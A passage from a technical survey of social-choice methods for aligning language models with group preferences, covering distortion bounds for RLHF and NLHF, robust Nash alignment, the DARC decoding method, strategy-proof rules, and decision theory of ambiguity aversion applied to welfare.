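The following table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove. They also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. The last column gives the bounds when there is also a limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point.

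| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D², and at least about β for large β | can grow exponentially with β |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a bound of 2D for the Borda count when people submit noisy rankings whose pairwise comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. This is tighter than the bound of D² when β exceeds about 3.8. At β = 4.6, 2D is 4.7 and D² is 5.5.

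In practice, developers limit how far the language model may move, and RLHF's guarantee then no longer holds. Suppose β is 4.6 and 100 people have the following utilities for three responses.

| Response | Utility for 96 people | Utility for 4 people | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If 99% of the comparisons involving a or b are against c, the reward model scores b above a, although a would win 69% of direct comparisons with b. This does no harm if the language model can produce c freely, because c has the highest reward and is also the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the limit keeps c rare, and the model mostly chooses between a and b. RLHF then favours b, although its average utility is about a fifth of a's. NLHF favours a because it uses the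 direct comparisons. At β = 10, in a similar population where one person in 5,000 wants b, a is 500 times as good as b.

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, RLHF's distortion has no limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one set of scores to users' votes between anonymous responses. The site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and such sampling can leave the distortion without a limit. The top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one below it. The result is theoretical, and Gölz and colleagues didn't measure how useful the ranked models are.

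The exponential loss also requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the language model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare responses from the starting model itself. The case against RLHF may be weakening. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab also co-wrote the original paper.

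### Guarding against errors in the preference table

NLHF uses a preference table, which gives the win rate for each pair of responses. It treats this table as exact, but the developer has to estimate it from limited data, so a narrow lead may be due to chance. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) look for the lottery with the highest win rate that is guaranteed against any opposing lottery and under any table in a set around the estimate.

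The set contains every table whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. The set is coupled because this limit applies to the sum rather than to each pair. Changing a win rate from 54% to 50% adds about 0.003 to the sum, while changing one from 75% to 50% adds about 0.14. The worst table in the set therefore tends to reverse narrow leads.

Finding the worst opponent and the worst table together is hard, because the effect of each depends on the other. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price on divergence and repeatedly adjust four things at once:

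1. The model's lottery shifts towards responses that win more often.
2. The opposing lottery shifts towards responses that beat the model's.
3. The table shifts against the model's lottery, but less so when the price is high.
4. The price rises if the table has gone over the budget and falls if it is within it.

The algorithm uses the last two gradients to predict the next one, which keeps the adjustments from cycling, and returns the average of the model's lotteries over all steps. For a finite list of responses, Ahmed and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best worst-case value to within some gap. Unless a further condition holds, this gap can be ρ/(4τ) or more, where τ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their first experiment, ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, so ρ/(4τ) is 1, the full range of a win rate. For that experiment they used a version of the training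 that finds the worst case exactly.

The experiment has 60 artificial prompts with three responses each, where the first response narrowly beats the second, the second clearly beats the third, and the third clearly beats the first. At a radius of 0.2, ordinary NLHF ended 0.032 below the best possible worst-case value, while robust training at the same radius ended 0.0014 below it. But when the test radius was only 0.05, lotteries trained for a radius of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary NLHF and didn't do better on any prompt.

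In the second experiment, a language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts. Three scoring rules represented people who like detail, brevity or balance. The estimated table gave the three rules equal weight, and the tests varied the weights. At every combination of training and test radius, the robust lottery won at least half of its comparisons with ordinary NLHF under at least 77% of the weightings, on average over the prompts. This measure counts even the narrowest win, so it doesn't show how much better the robust lottery was.

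The third experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize posts. Three language models not used in the training then judged its summaries against those from ordinary NLHF on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust model's summary.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
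| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust model did better in five of the six cases, but no radius was best for every judge. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of the three experiments verifies their guarantee. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about people's welfare, because scoring rules and language models replaced human judges.

The method protects the win rate against errors in the labels and doesn't use people's utilities, but the straight-line bound gives an indirect guarantee for welfare. Suppose β is 4.6, the true table is in the set, and the robust lottery wins at least 1/2 − g of its comparisons against every allowed lottery. Its average utility is then at least 43% of the best lottery's, minus 0.87g. Even with a perfectly known table, where g could be zero, the guarantee would be only 43%. The rest of the possible loss comes from not knowing how strongly people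 feel, and no set of preference tables includes that uncertainty.

### Guarding against disagreement when the model answers

A developer can also leave the trained language model unchanged and be cautious when choosing which of its responses to show. Zou and colleagues do this with DARC, short for Disagreement-Aware Alignment via Risk-Constrained Decoding:

1. The language model generates several candidate responses to a prompt.
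2. Several people rate each candidate. If this is impractical, a reward model scores a few rewordings of it instead.
3. The system combines each candidate's ratings into one cautious score, using the price-based formula given earlier.
4. The system shows the candidate with the highest cautious score.

A variant called DARC-ε keeps the candidates whose cautious score is within ε of the highest, then picks the one whose ratings vary least. Another, DARC-τ, excludes candidates whose cautious score is more than τ below their average rating.

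For example, suppose five people rate one response 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, and another 8, 8, 8, 8 and 7. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7.8. With a penalty of 1 per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, their cautious scores are 5.6 and 7.7, so DARC picks the second.

The distributions that DARC considers contain only ratings that somebody gave, in different proportions, which amounts to giving some raters more weight than others. This protects against an unrepresentative sample. But the cautious score still penalizes disagreement after a million ratings, when the true proportions are no longer in doubt. The penalty then reflects concern for dissatisfied people rather than uncertainty. Zou and colleagues distinguish the cautious score from a simpler rule based on the mean-dispersion formula, whose penalty shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

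With human ratings, DARC therefore protects people's reported satisfaction, provided that ratings are comparable between people. With a reward model, it guards against scores that change when the wording does. Zou and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees carry over to reward models, but they checked how well the variation in scores predicts human disagreement and found a rank correlation of 0.65. Of the 100 prompts with the most variation in scores, 64 were also among the 100 with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance.

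In the human experiment, one group's ratings were used to choose the responses, and another group rated the chosen responses. The table compares DARC with choosing the response that has the highest average score.

| Method | Average rating, all prompts | Average over the worst 10% of prompts | Average rating, most disputed 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 |
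| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 | 8.18 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 |

Caution raised the average rating as well as the low end. A likely reason is the optimizer's curse, since a high average from a few raters who disagree is more likely to be due to chance. The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper gives DARC-ε's improvement on the most disputed prompts as 0.72 in the table and 1.04 in a second breakdown. On the least disputed fifth of prompts, DARC-ε and the ordinary method tied on 80 of 100. The worst 10% is a share of prompts rather than people, so the results don't show whether the people who are hardest to please did any better.

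Reward-model scores showed the more usual tradeoff, in which caution lowers the average. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, DARC-ε reduced the average score on a standard set of prompts from 4.53 to 4.46 and the variation across rewordings from 6.50 to 5.29.

DARC can also guard against a faulty reward model by combining cautious scores from several models and giving more weight to the lowest. With three reward models, DARC-ε did better than the ordinary method on 296 of 500 prompts and worse on 36. But the same three models judged the results, so the test can't detect errors they share.

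### What honest answers can cost

These methods protect against chance errors and disagreement, but not against people who exaggerate. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules for models that choose between two responses to each query. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and measures welfare as the gain over choosing by coin toss.

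Random dictatorship draws a person with fixed probabilities and does what she wants. Like the random scoring rules for rankings, it is strategy-proof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can at least closely approximate the rule's average effect on everyone's welfare, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. But they also prove that, whatever the probabilities, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total for some preferences, unless the total counts only one person's welfare.

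For example, suppose 99 people prefer response x to response y by 0.005 each and one person prefers y by 1. Choosing y gives a total about 0.25 higher than a coin toss would. Random dictatorship with equal probabilities chooses x 99% of the time, so its total is about 0.25 lower than the coin toss. A majority vote, which is also strategy-proof here, does slightly worse because it always chooses x. Both rules prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but here one person's preference for y outweighs the other 99 preferences combined.

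Part of the loss comes from measuring welfare relative to a coin toss. If each person's less preferred response counts as zero instead, random dictatorship has an expected total welfare of 0.5 in this example, and the best possible is 1. The theorem is also limited to random dictatorships. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all strategy-proof rules is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options.

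Ordinary RLHF is close to these rules. If the queries in training match those in use, and the model picks each response as often as the reward model predicts people would, RLHF has the same effect on welfare as drawing a random labeller for each query and following her answer. When labellers choose consistently, RLHF is therefore strategy-proof, but it ignores how strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that training maximizes the reward, which can make the model almost always choose a response that people only narrowly prefer.

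Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare. For kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how much they cared. The theorem's extreme case, where a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else weakly disagrees, didn't arise.

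In the language model data from 2,387 people, random dictatorship, RLHF and even the model with the highest total utility each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. A developer can prevent this by maximizing total utility subject to a minimum for each person. Average utility falls as the minimum rises, mainly because a few people have preferences that are hard to meet without making others worse off. Like MaxMin-RLHF, this approach treats the fitted preferences as exact, so the minimum is only as reliable as the estimates. It also depends on how strongly people say they feel, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

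## How worst-case welfare corresponds to ambiguity aversion

Decision theorists developed many worst-case rules to describe how one person chooses when she doesn't know the probabilities of outcomes. Much of the same mathematics applies to an agent that doesn't know a group's utilities, although unknown utilities raise a problem of scale that unknown probabilities do not.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. The bettor knows that urn A contains 50 of each colour but knows nothing about the mix in urn B. Someone draws one ball at random from each urn, and a correct bet on the colour of either ball pays $100. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, report that people usually don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn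 A to either bet on urn B.

No probabilities for urn B can explain these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B must think black has a probability below 1/2 in urn B. By the same reasoning, she must think red does too. But the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, she has too little information to settle on one probability, so she considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. Suppose she thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in urn B are black, and that her utility is proportional to money. A bet on black from urn B is then worth at least $40, and so is a bet on red, while either bet on urn A is worth exactly $50. Both bets on urn B can look worse than $50 because each has a different worst-case mix of balls.

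### The axioms of maxmin expected utility

An act is a choice whose outcome depends on the state of the world, as a bet's outcome depends on the ball. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published their result in 1989, assume that a person can rank all acts consistently, that her ranking has no sudden jumps, and that she never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state. Expected utility theory makes these assumptions too, and adds the independence axiom. If she prefers act f to act g, she must also prefer a mixture of f and any third act h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace this axiom with two others:

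- Certainty-independence makes the same requirement, but only if h has the same outcome in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Urn B shows why they weaken independence. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever the mix of balls, so if she dislikes ambiguity she would prefer the coin toss to either bet. The independence axiom doesn't allow this preference. The coin toss mixes black with red, and betting on red is the same as mixing red with red, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between the coin toss and betting on red. Certainty-independence allows her preference because it only covers mixing with an h that has the same outcome in every state, and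 such an h can't offset uncertainty in this way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies all of these axioms exactly when she ranks each act f by

min E_P[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and the minimum covers every probability distribution P in some closed, convex set C. Unless she is indifferent among all acts, her preferences determine C uniquely.

The proof represents each act as a list of utilities, one for each state, and gives it a score. Certainty-independence implies that doubling every utility in a list doubles its score, and that adding the same amount to every utility raises the score by that amount. Uncertainty aversion implies that the score of a mixture is at least the average of the scores of the acts in it. A score with these properties is the lowest of a family of linear scores. Because an act that is better in every state can't score lower, each linear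 score is an average of the utilities under some probability distribution.

### Utility profiles as states of the world

The following table translates these terms for an agent that acts for a group.

| One person facing unknown probabilities | An agent facing unknown utilities |
|---|---|
| State, such as the colour of the ball | Utility profile |
| Act, such as a bet | Option or lottery |
| Utility of the outcome in a state | Total welfare at a profile |
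| Set of distributions over states | Set of distributions over profiles |
| Act with the same outcome in every state | Lottery with the same total welfare at every profile |

With these substitutions, distributionally robust welfare becomes maxmin expected utility, and maximin welfare is its most cautious form. Gilboa and Schmeidler say their axioms also support Wald's rule for statistical decisions, which they distinguish from Savage's minimax regret.

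In the running example, where three people rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, the uniform lottery is the counterpart of urn A. Under unit-sum normalization, its total utility is 1.67 at every plausible profile, whereas a alone guarantees only 1 and b only 0.67. The lottery removes the uncertainty because each person's utilities must add up to 1, just as tossing a coin to choose a colour removes it because the probabilities of black and red must add up to 1.

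The translation works best when welfare is the sum of people's utilities. A coin toss between two options then has the average of their welfare at every utility profile, just as mixing two acts averages their utilities in every state. If welfare is instead the lowest of people's expected utilities, a coin toss can have higher welfare than this average. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Each option has a minimum of 0, but a coin toss between them gives both people an expected utility of 1/2. An egalitarian agent would therefore prefer the coin toss even if it knew all the utilities, so its preference for lotteries doesn't necessarily show ambiguity aversion.

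### Related rules and the axioms they give up

Other rules for choosing under ambiguity can be translated into welfare terms in the same way. Suppose an agent considers two distributions over profiles. Option x has an expected welfare of 1 under one distribution and 9 under the other, while option y has 4.5 under both. For rules that need probabilities for the two distributions, we assume 1/2 each. Expected welfare is then 5 for x and 4.5 for y, which favours x. The table shows how other rules score the options and which requirement of maxmin expected utility each rule does not meet.

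| Rule | Score of x | Score of y | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 1 | 4.5 | – |
| Variational, with a Kullback–Leibler price | 1.69 | 4.5 | Certainty-independence |
| Smooth ambiguity, with a square root | 4 | 4.5 | Certainty-independence |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | 5 | 4.5 | Uncertainty aversion |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 3.5 | 4.5 | A ranking that doesn't depend on the menu |

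Variational preferences replace the set of distributions with a price. As Bariletto and colleagues explain, the agent considers every distribution P but adds a penalty c(P) for implausible ones, so an option's score is

min { E_P[W(x, u)] + c(P) }.

A penalty that is zero inside a set of probability distributions and infinite outside it gives maxmin expected utility. The cautious score in DARC, a method for choosing among a language model's responses, is also of this type. In the table, the penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal probabilities.

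With a penalty like this, the agent's caution depends on how much is at stake. Suppose x and y each have a 1 in 20 chance of going ahead, and welfare is otherwise zero. The expected welfare of x is then 0.05 or 0.45, so x scores 0.230, while y scores 0.225. The agent switches from y to x. Certainty-independence rules out this switch because both options were mixed with the same constant.

The smooth ambiguity model assigns probabilities to the distributions. The agent calculates an option's expected welfare under each distribution, transforms the results with a curve that flattens as welfare rises, and averages them. A sharper bend in the curve gives the worse distributions more weight. With a square root, the average for x is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which corresponds to a welfare of 4. If the agent mixes both options half and half with a constant welfare of 20, x is equivalent to a welfare of 12.42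 and y to 12.25, so x again overtakes y. With this curve, unlike with the penalty, multiplying all welfare by the same number never changes the choice. Bariletto and colleagues use the smooth model to develop a robust optimization method, with a Bayesian technique that derives the distributions' probabilities from data.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected welfare. It satisfies certainty-independence, but it can rank an uncertain option above a hedge. Suppose one option has welfare 0, 2 and 0 at three profiles, and another has 0, 0 and 2. A coin toss between them has 0, 1 and 1, so it halves the highest welfare without raising the lowest. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss below either option if it gives any weight to the best case. In the five-person example, Hurwicz's rule chooses a over b whatever the weights, because a has the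 higher minimum (1 against 0.67) and the higher maximum (3.67 against 3.5).

Minimax regret satisfies a version of the full independence axiom, because mixing every option on the menu with the same h shrinks all regrets in proportion and preserves their order. But its ranking of two options can depend on a third, as the earlier examples showed, and this also affects choices between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose urn B could contain any number of black balls, and the only bets available are on black from urn A and black from urn B. Betting on urn A could cost the bettor $50 in expected winnings, if all the balls in urn B are black. Betting on urn B could also cost her $50, if none are, so she is indifferent. If she can also bet on red, a bet on black from urn B could cost her $100, because all the balls might be red. Her largest regret for urn A is still $50, so she now prefers urn A.

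### Unknown tastes and unknown probabilities

Most of the theory of ambiguity concerns problems like betting on Ellsberg's urns, where the bettor knows how much she would like to win $100 but not how likely she is to win it. An agent acting for a group may instead know exactly what each person will get but not how much they will value it. Gilboa and Schmeidler use the same utility function in every state. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) explicitly assumes that the decision-maker can rank any two acts whose outcomes don't depend on the state. An agent that doesn't know people's utilities may be unable to rank two such acts, such as choosing *a* for certain and choosing *b* for certain.

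The translation above avoids this problem by treating amounts of welfare as the outcomes. A total of 3 is then better than a total of 2 whatever the profile. But this requires a scale for comparing totals at different profiles, which the axioms don't provide.

If one person has a single utility function, doubling it doubles her utility in every state and leaves her ranking of acts unchanged. But if each profile has its own utility functions, doubling the utilities at only one profile can change which profile is worst. The normalization therefore needs to be justified on other grounds, and the choice can decide the result, as it does under maximin in the five-person example.

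### Caution over a set of utility functions

*Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) applies worst-case reasoning directly to tastes. It considers a person who knows the probabilities but is unsure how much she values the outcomes. She acts as if she had a set of utility functions and judges each gamble by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. This is the single-person counterpart of maximin welfare, and it has the same problem that the result depends on how each utility function is scaled.

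*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) solves this problem by comparing amounts of money instead of utilities. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed payment that a person likes exactly as much as the gamble. In the model, the person calculates the certainty equivalent under each of her possible utility functions and uses the lowest. If she thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

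The model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explains a well-known violation of expected utility theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between gambles A and B in the table below, and then between C and D. More than half chose A and D. But C is a 25% chance of playing A and D is a 25% chance of playing B, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. The model reproduces the common choices with only two utility functions, −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, where x is the amount in dollars.

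| Gamble | Certainty equivalent under −e^(−0.0002x) | Certainty equivalent under x^0.8 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

Only A involves no risk, so it is the only option whose value doesn't depend on the utility function. The axiom behind the model, negative certainty independence, allows people to favour sure payments for this reason. If someone prefers a gamble to a sure payment, and both are then mixed with the same third gamble, she must still prefer the mixture containing the first gamble. But if she prefers the sure payment, mixing may reverse her preference.

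The same two functions show why Maccheroni's rule needs a common scale. Adding 1 to the exponential function, so that receiving nothing has utility 0, gives 1 − e^(−0.0002x), which never exceeds 1. The other function gives these four gambles expected utilities of between about 150 and 610. The lowest expected utility therefore always comes from the exponential function, and the rule chooses A and C. If we multiply the exponential function by a million, the lowest always comes from the other function, and the rule chooses B and D. This rescaling doesn't change the person's attitudes or her certainty equivalents, so cautious expected utility chooses A and D in both cases.

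Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, call one preference more ambiguity-averse than another if someone who holds it is more inclined to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain one. They show that ranking acts by their lowest certainty equivalent over a set of preferences produces the least ambiguity-averse preference that is at least as averse as every member of the set. They prove this for acts with unknown probabilities, and maxmin expected utility is a special case. They note that the result also holds for risk.

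An agent could use certainty equivalents for a group by finding the guaranteed payment to each person that would produce as much welfare as an option does at a given profile. The payment stays the same if everyone's utilities double at that profile, so the agent no longer needs a common scale across profiles, but it still has to compare people. Suppose an option gives Ann 3 units of utility and Ben 1, and every dollar gives each of them 0.1. The option is equivalent to paying each of them $20. If all of Ann's utilities double, it is equivalent to about $23 each. An agent that can't say whether Ann's utilities should count double doesn't know which figure to use.

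People may also have been cautious already when they answered the agent's questions. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva argue that uncertainty about which utility function to use also explains the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. If someone offers only $3,500 for a gamble that may be worth $4,500 to her, her answer already reflects her worst case. An agent that treats $3,500 as her best estimate and guards against still lower values adds its own caution to hers.

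### Combining sets of utility functions

In *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012) ask what set of utility functions society should have when each person has a set of possible utility functions. Any such set defines a unanimity ranking, in which x ranks at least as high as y only if every function in the set gives x at least as much utility as y. This ranking is usually incomplete. In the five-person example, with total welfare as society's utility, it ranks b above c but doesn't rank a against either.

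Danan and colleagues adapt two standard requirements from social choice theory:

- Pareto: if every possible utility function of every person rates x at least as high as y, so must every function in society's set.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's possible utilities for x and y depend only on each person's possible utilities for x and y.

They prove that, with at least three outcomes, these requirements hold exactly when society's set has the form

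U = the union of all the sets (θ₁U₁ + ... + θₙUₙ + γ).

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' sets of utility functions, and their sum contains every function made by adding one function from each set. The weights θ₁ to θₙ are non-negative, γ is a constant, and the union covers every combination of weights and γ in some closed, bounded and convex set. Danan and colleagues call such rules multi-utilitarian because society can be unsure both how much weight each person deserves and what each person wants.

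If society's utility must also be fully determined whenever everyone's individual utility is, only one list of weights remains. When all the weights equal 1 and the constant is 0, society's set consists of the total-welfare functions that an agent considers when it adds up people's utilities and allows every combination of individually plausible functions.

The Pareto requirement matters more here than with known utilities. If the agent respects only unanimous indifference, each person's set of possible utility functions can enter the formula twice, once added and once subtracted, with a different function from the set each time. Suppose two people's utilities for an option each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two sets gives a range from 0 to 2. Doubling that sum and then subtracting the original sum gives a range from −2 to 4, because the subtracted utilities can differ from the added ones.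 With known utilities, both calculations give the same answer. The full Pareto requirement rules out the subtraction.

The theorem also implies that if the utility of anyone with a positive weight is uncertain, so is society's. An agent might want to avoid this by replacing each person's set of possible utility functions with the set's average. But if utilities needn't add up to a fixed total, evidence about option c can shift the average utilities of options a and b even when it leaves their possible utilities unchanged. Using averages would then violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Danan and colleagues instead suggest letting society depart from expected utility, for instance by using a maxmin criterion.

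### From unanimity to maximin

An agent with an incomplete ranking still has to choose. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) describes Truman Bewley's proposal that the agent keep its current option unless another is better under every distribution in the set. In the five-person example, an agent that follows this rule and accepts ties would move from c to b, but would stay with a or b if it started there, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

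Echenique and colleagues study a stricter rule, under which the agent moves only if the new option's worst case is better than the current option's best case. Under this rule, the agent would stay with c even though all five people rank b above c, because b's total could be as low as 0.67 and c's could be as high as 2. The rule is meant to describe people who know the range of possible results for each option but can't compare the options state by state. An agent that can compare the options at each profile doesn't need to discard that information.

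Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues show how an agent can get from the unanimity ranking to a complete one. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. The unanimity ranking represents objective rationality, and two axioms connect it to a complete, subjectively rational ranking:

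- Consistency: the complete ranking keeps every comparison in the unanimity ranking.
- Caution: if an uncertain act isn't at least as good as a constant one under every distribution, the decision-maker ranks the constant act at least as high.

Together with some standard conditions, including certainty-independence, these axioms imply maxmin expected utility over the same set of distributions that defines the unanimity ranking. Uncertainty aversion follows from these assumptions, so it isn't assumed separately.

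Suppose the agent compares option a in the five-person example with an option that has the same total welfare, k, at every profile. If k is 1 or less, a is at least as good at every profile, so by Consistency the agent ranks a at least as high. If k is above 1, a falls short of k at some profile, so by Caution the agent ranks the constant option at least as high. Assuming its preferences are continuous, the agent must therefore be indifferent between option a and a guaranteed total of 1. By the same argument, it must be indifferent between option b and a guaranteed total of 0.67. It therefore prefers a to b, and more generally ranks all options by their lowest total welfare across profiles.

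According to *Objective rationality* (2016), Consistency ensures that the complete ranking uses the same utility function as the unanimity ranking, and Caution ensures that it uses the same set of distributions. Gilboa and colleagues note that without Caution, the complete ranking could use a smaller set, or even a single distribution, in which case it would be ordinary expected utility. They describe Caution as much more demanding than Consistency and acknowledge that many people consider the resulting rule too extreme. When 99 people prefer a to b and one prefers b to a, the total for a can range from 49.5 to 99.5. Because the low end is below the coin toss's guaranteed 50, Caution alone requires the agent to rank the coin toss at least as high as a.

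The result also depends on what counts as a constant. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with a person who ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in a set. They complete this ranking by choosing a sure payment whenever the ranking can't establish that the gamble is at least as good. They prove that the only complete ranking that fits this approach orders gambles by their lowest certainty equivalent. The same principle therefore leads to maximin welfare if the agent treats a fixed amount of welfare as safe, and to cautious expected utility if it treats a fixed amount of money that way.

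## Should an agent acting for others be averse to ambiguity?

The theorems about ambiguity show which axioms lead to which rule, but they don't establish whether an agent should accept those axioms when other people bear the consequences. Supporters of expected welfare think the agent should use one probability distribution, even if choosing it is partly a matter of judgment, while supporters of caution think the agent should keep a set of distributions and give more weight to the unfavourable ones.

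### Harsanyi's argument for expected welfare

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximizing expected welfare. He assumed that every person maximizes expected utility, that a planner acting for them does too, and that the planner respects any preference or indifference that everyone shares. From these assumptions, he proved that the planner must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities.

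If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. The value it gives a lottery can therefore depend only on each person's expected utility. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of her expected utilities from the two. A planner that maximizes expected utility must also value the coin toss at the average of its values for the two lotteries. Because the planner's value preserves averages in this way, it must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

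*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) points out that the people in Harsanyi's theorem have different tastes but identical beliefs. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) instead allows each person to have a set of probability distributions. A person "unambiguously" prefers one policy to another if it is better under every distribution in her set. If people's tastes are diverse enough and the planner respects the unambiguous preferences that everyone shares, it must still use a weighted sum of utilities, and it can consider only distributions that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. For example, if the French government puts the probability of severe global warming between 10% and 50%, and the British government between 40% and 60%, a planner acting for both must stay between 40% and 50%. It may pick one number in that range but doesn't have to.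 Respect for unanimity therefore supports adding up utilities, but Harsanyi's planner uses a single distribution because Harsanyi assumes that it maximizes expected utility.

Maximizing expected welfare also has a practical advantage for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose it chooses 1,000 times between a guaranteed welfare of 50 and an option that yields 60 or 45 with equal probability, independently each time. An agent that uses maximin takes the guarantee every time, for a total of 50,000. An agent that maximizes expected welfare can expect 52,500, with a standard deviation of about 237, so it is almost certain to do better. Repetition protects the agent against bad luck, but not against a wrong estimate of the probability. If the true chance of getting 60 is 20% in every decision, the expected total is only 48,000. An agent that saw how its earlier choices turned out would soon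 notice the mistake, but people's utilities are hard to observe even afterwards. The advantage is therefore a good reason not to apply maximin to each decision separately, but it doesn't justify relying on a single estimate of the probability.

### Inconsistent plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd or irrational. They use an urn with balls of three colours, and their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives the numbers. The same numbers can describe a town choosing between a library and a swimming pool that knows profile 1 has probability 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 is divided between profiles 2 and 3.

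| Option | Welfare in profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Lowest expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

If the town judges each option by its lowest expected welfare, it prefers the pool. Suppose a free survey can show whether profile 3 is true. If it is, the two buildings are equally good. If it isn't, the town updates every distribution in its set, and the probability of profile 1 can then be anything from 1/3 to 1. The library's lowest expected welfare is now 3.33 and the pool's is 0, so the town builds the library. The town preferred the pool before the survey, but it would not prefer the pool after either result.

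Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to each way of dealing with this conflict:

- The town can fail to foresee its change of mind. Suppose it can order the library today or pay 0.1 units of welfare to decide after the survey. It pays because it expects to build the pool, but if the survey rules out profile 3, it builds the library. In every profile it ends up with 0.1 less than if it had ordered the library at once.
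- The town can foresee its change of mind and refuse the survey. The survey would reduce its lowest expected welfare from 6.67 to 3.33, so it would even pay to avoid the information.
- The town can keep to its original plan, but its choice may then depend on costs it can no longer recover. Suppose both buildings are worthless in profile 3 unless the town first builds a road, at a cost of 3. Without the road, the library has the higher lowest expected welfare (3.33 against 0). With the road, the pool does (3.67 against 0.33), so the town builds the road and plans a pool. If the survey then rules out profile 3, the road no longer matters. But a town that keeps to its plans builds the pool if it has paid for the road and the library if it hasn't.

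### Commitment, expectations and sets of distributions

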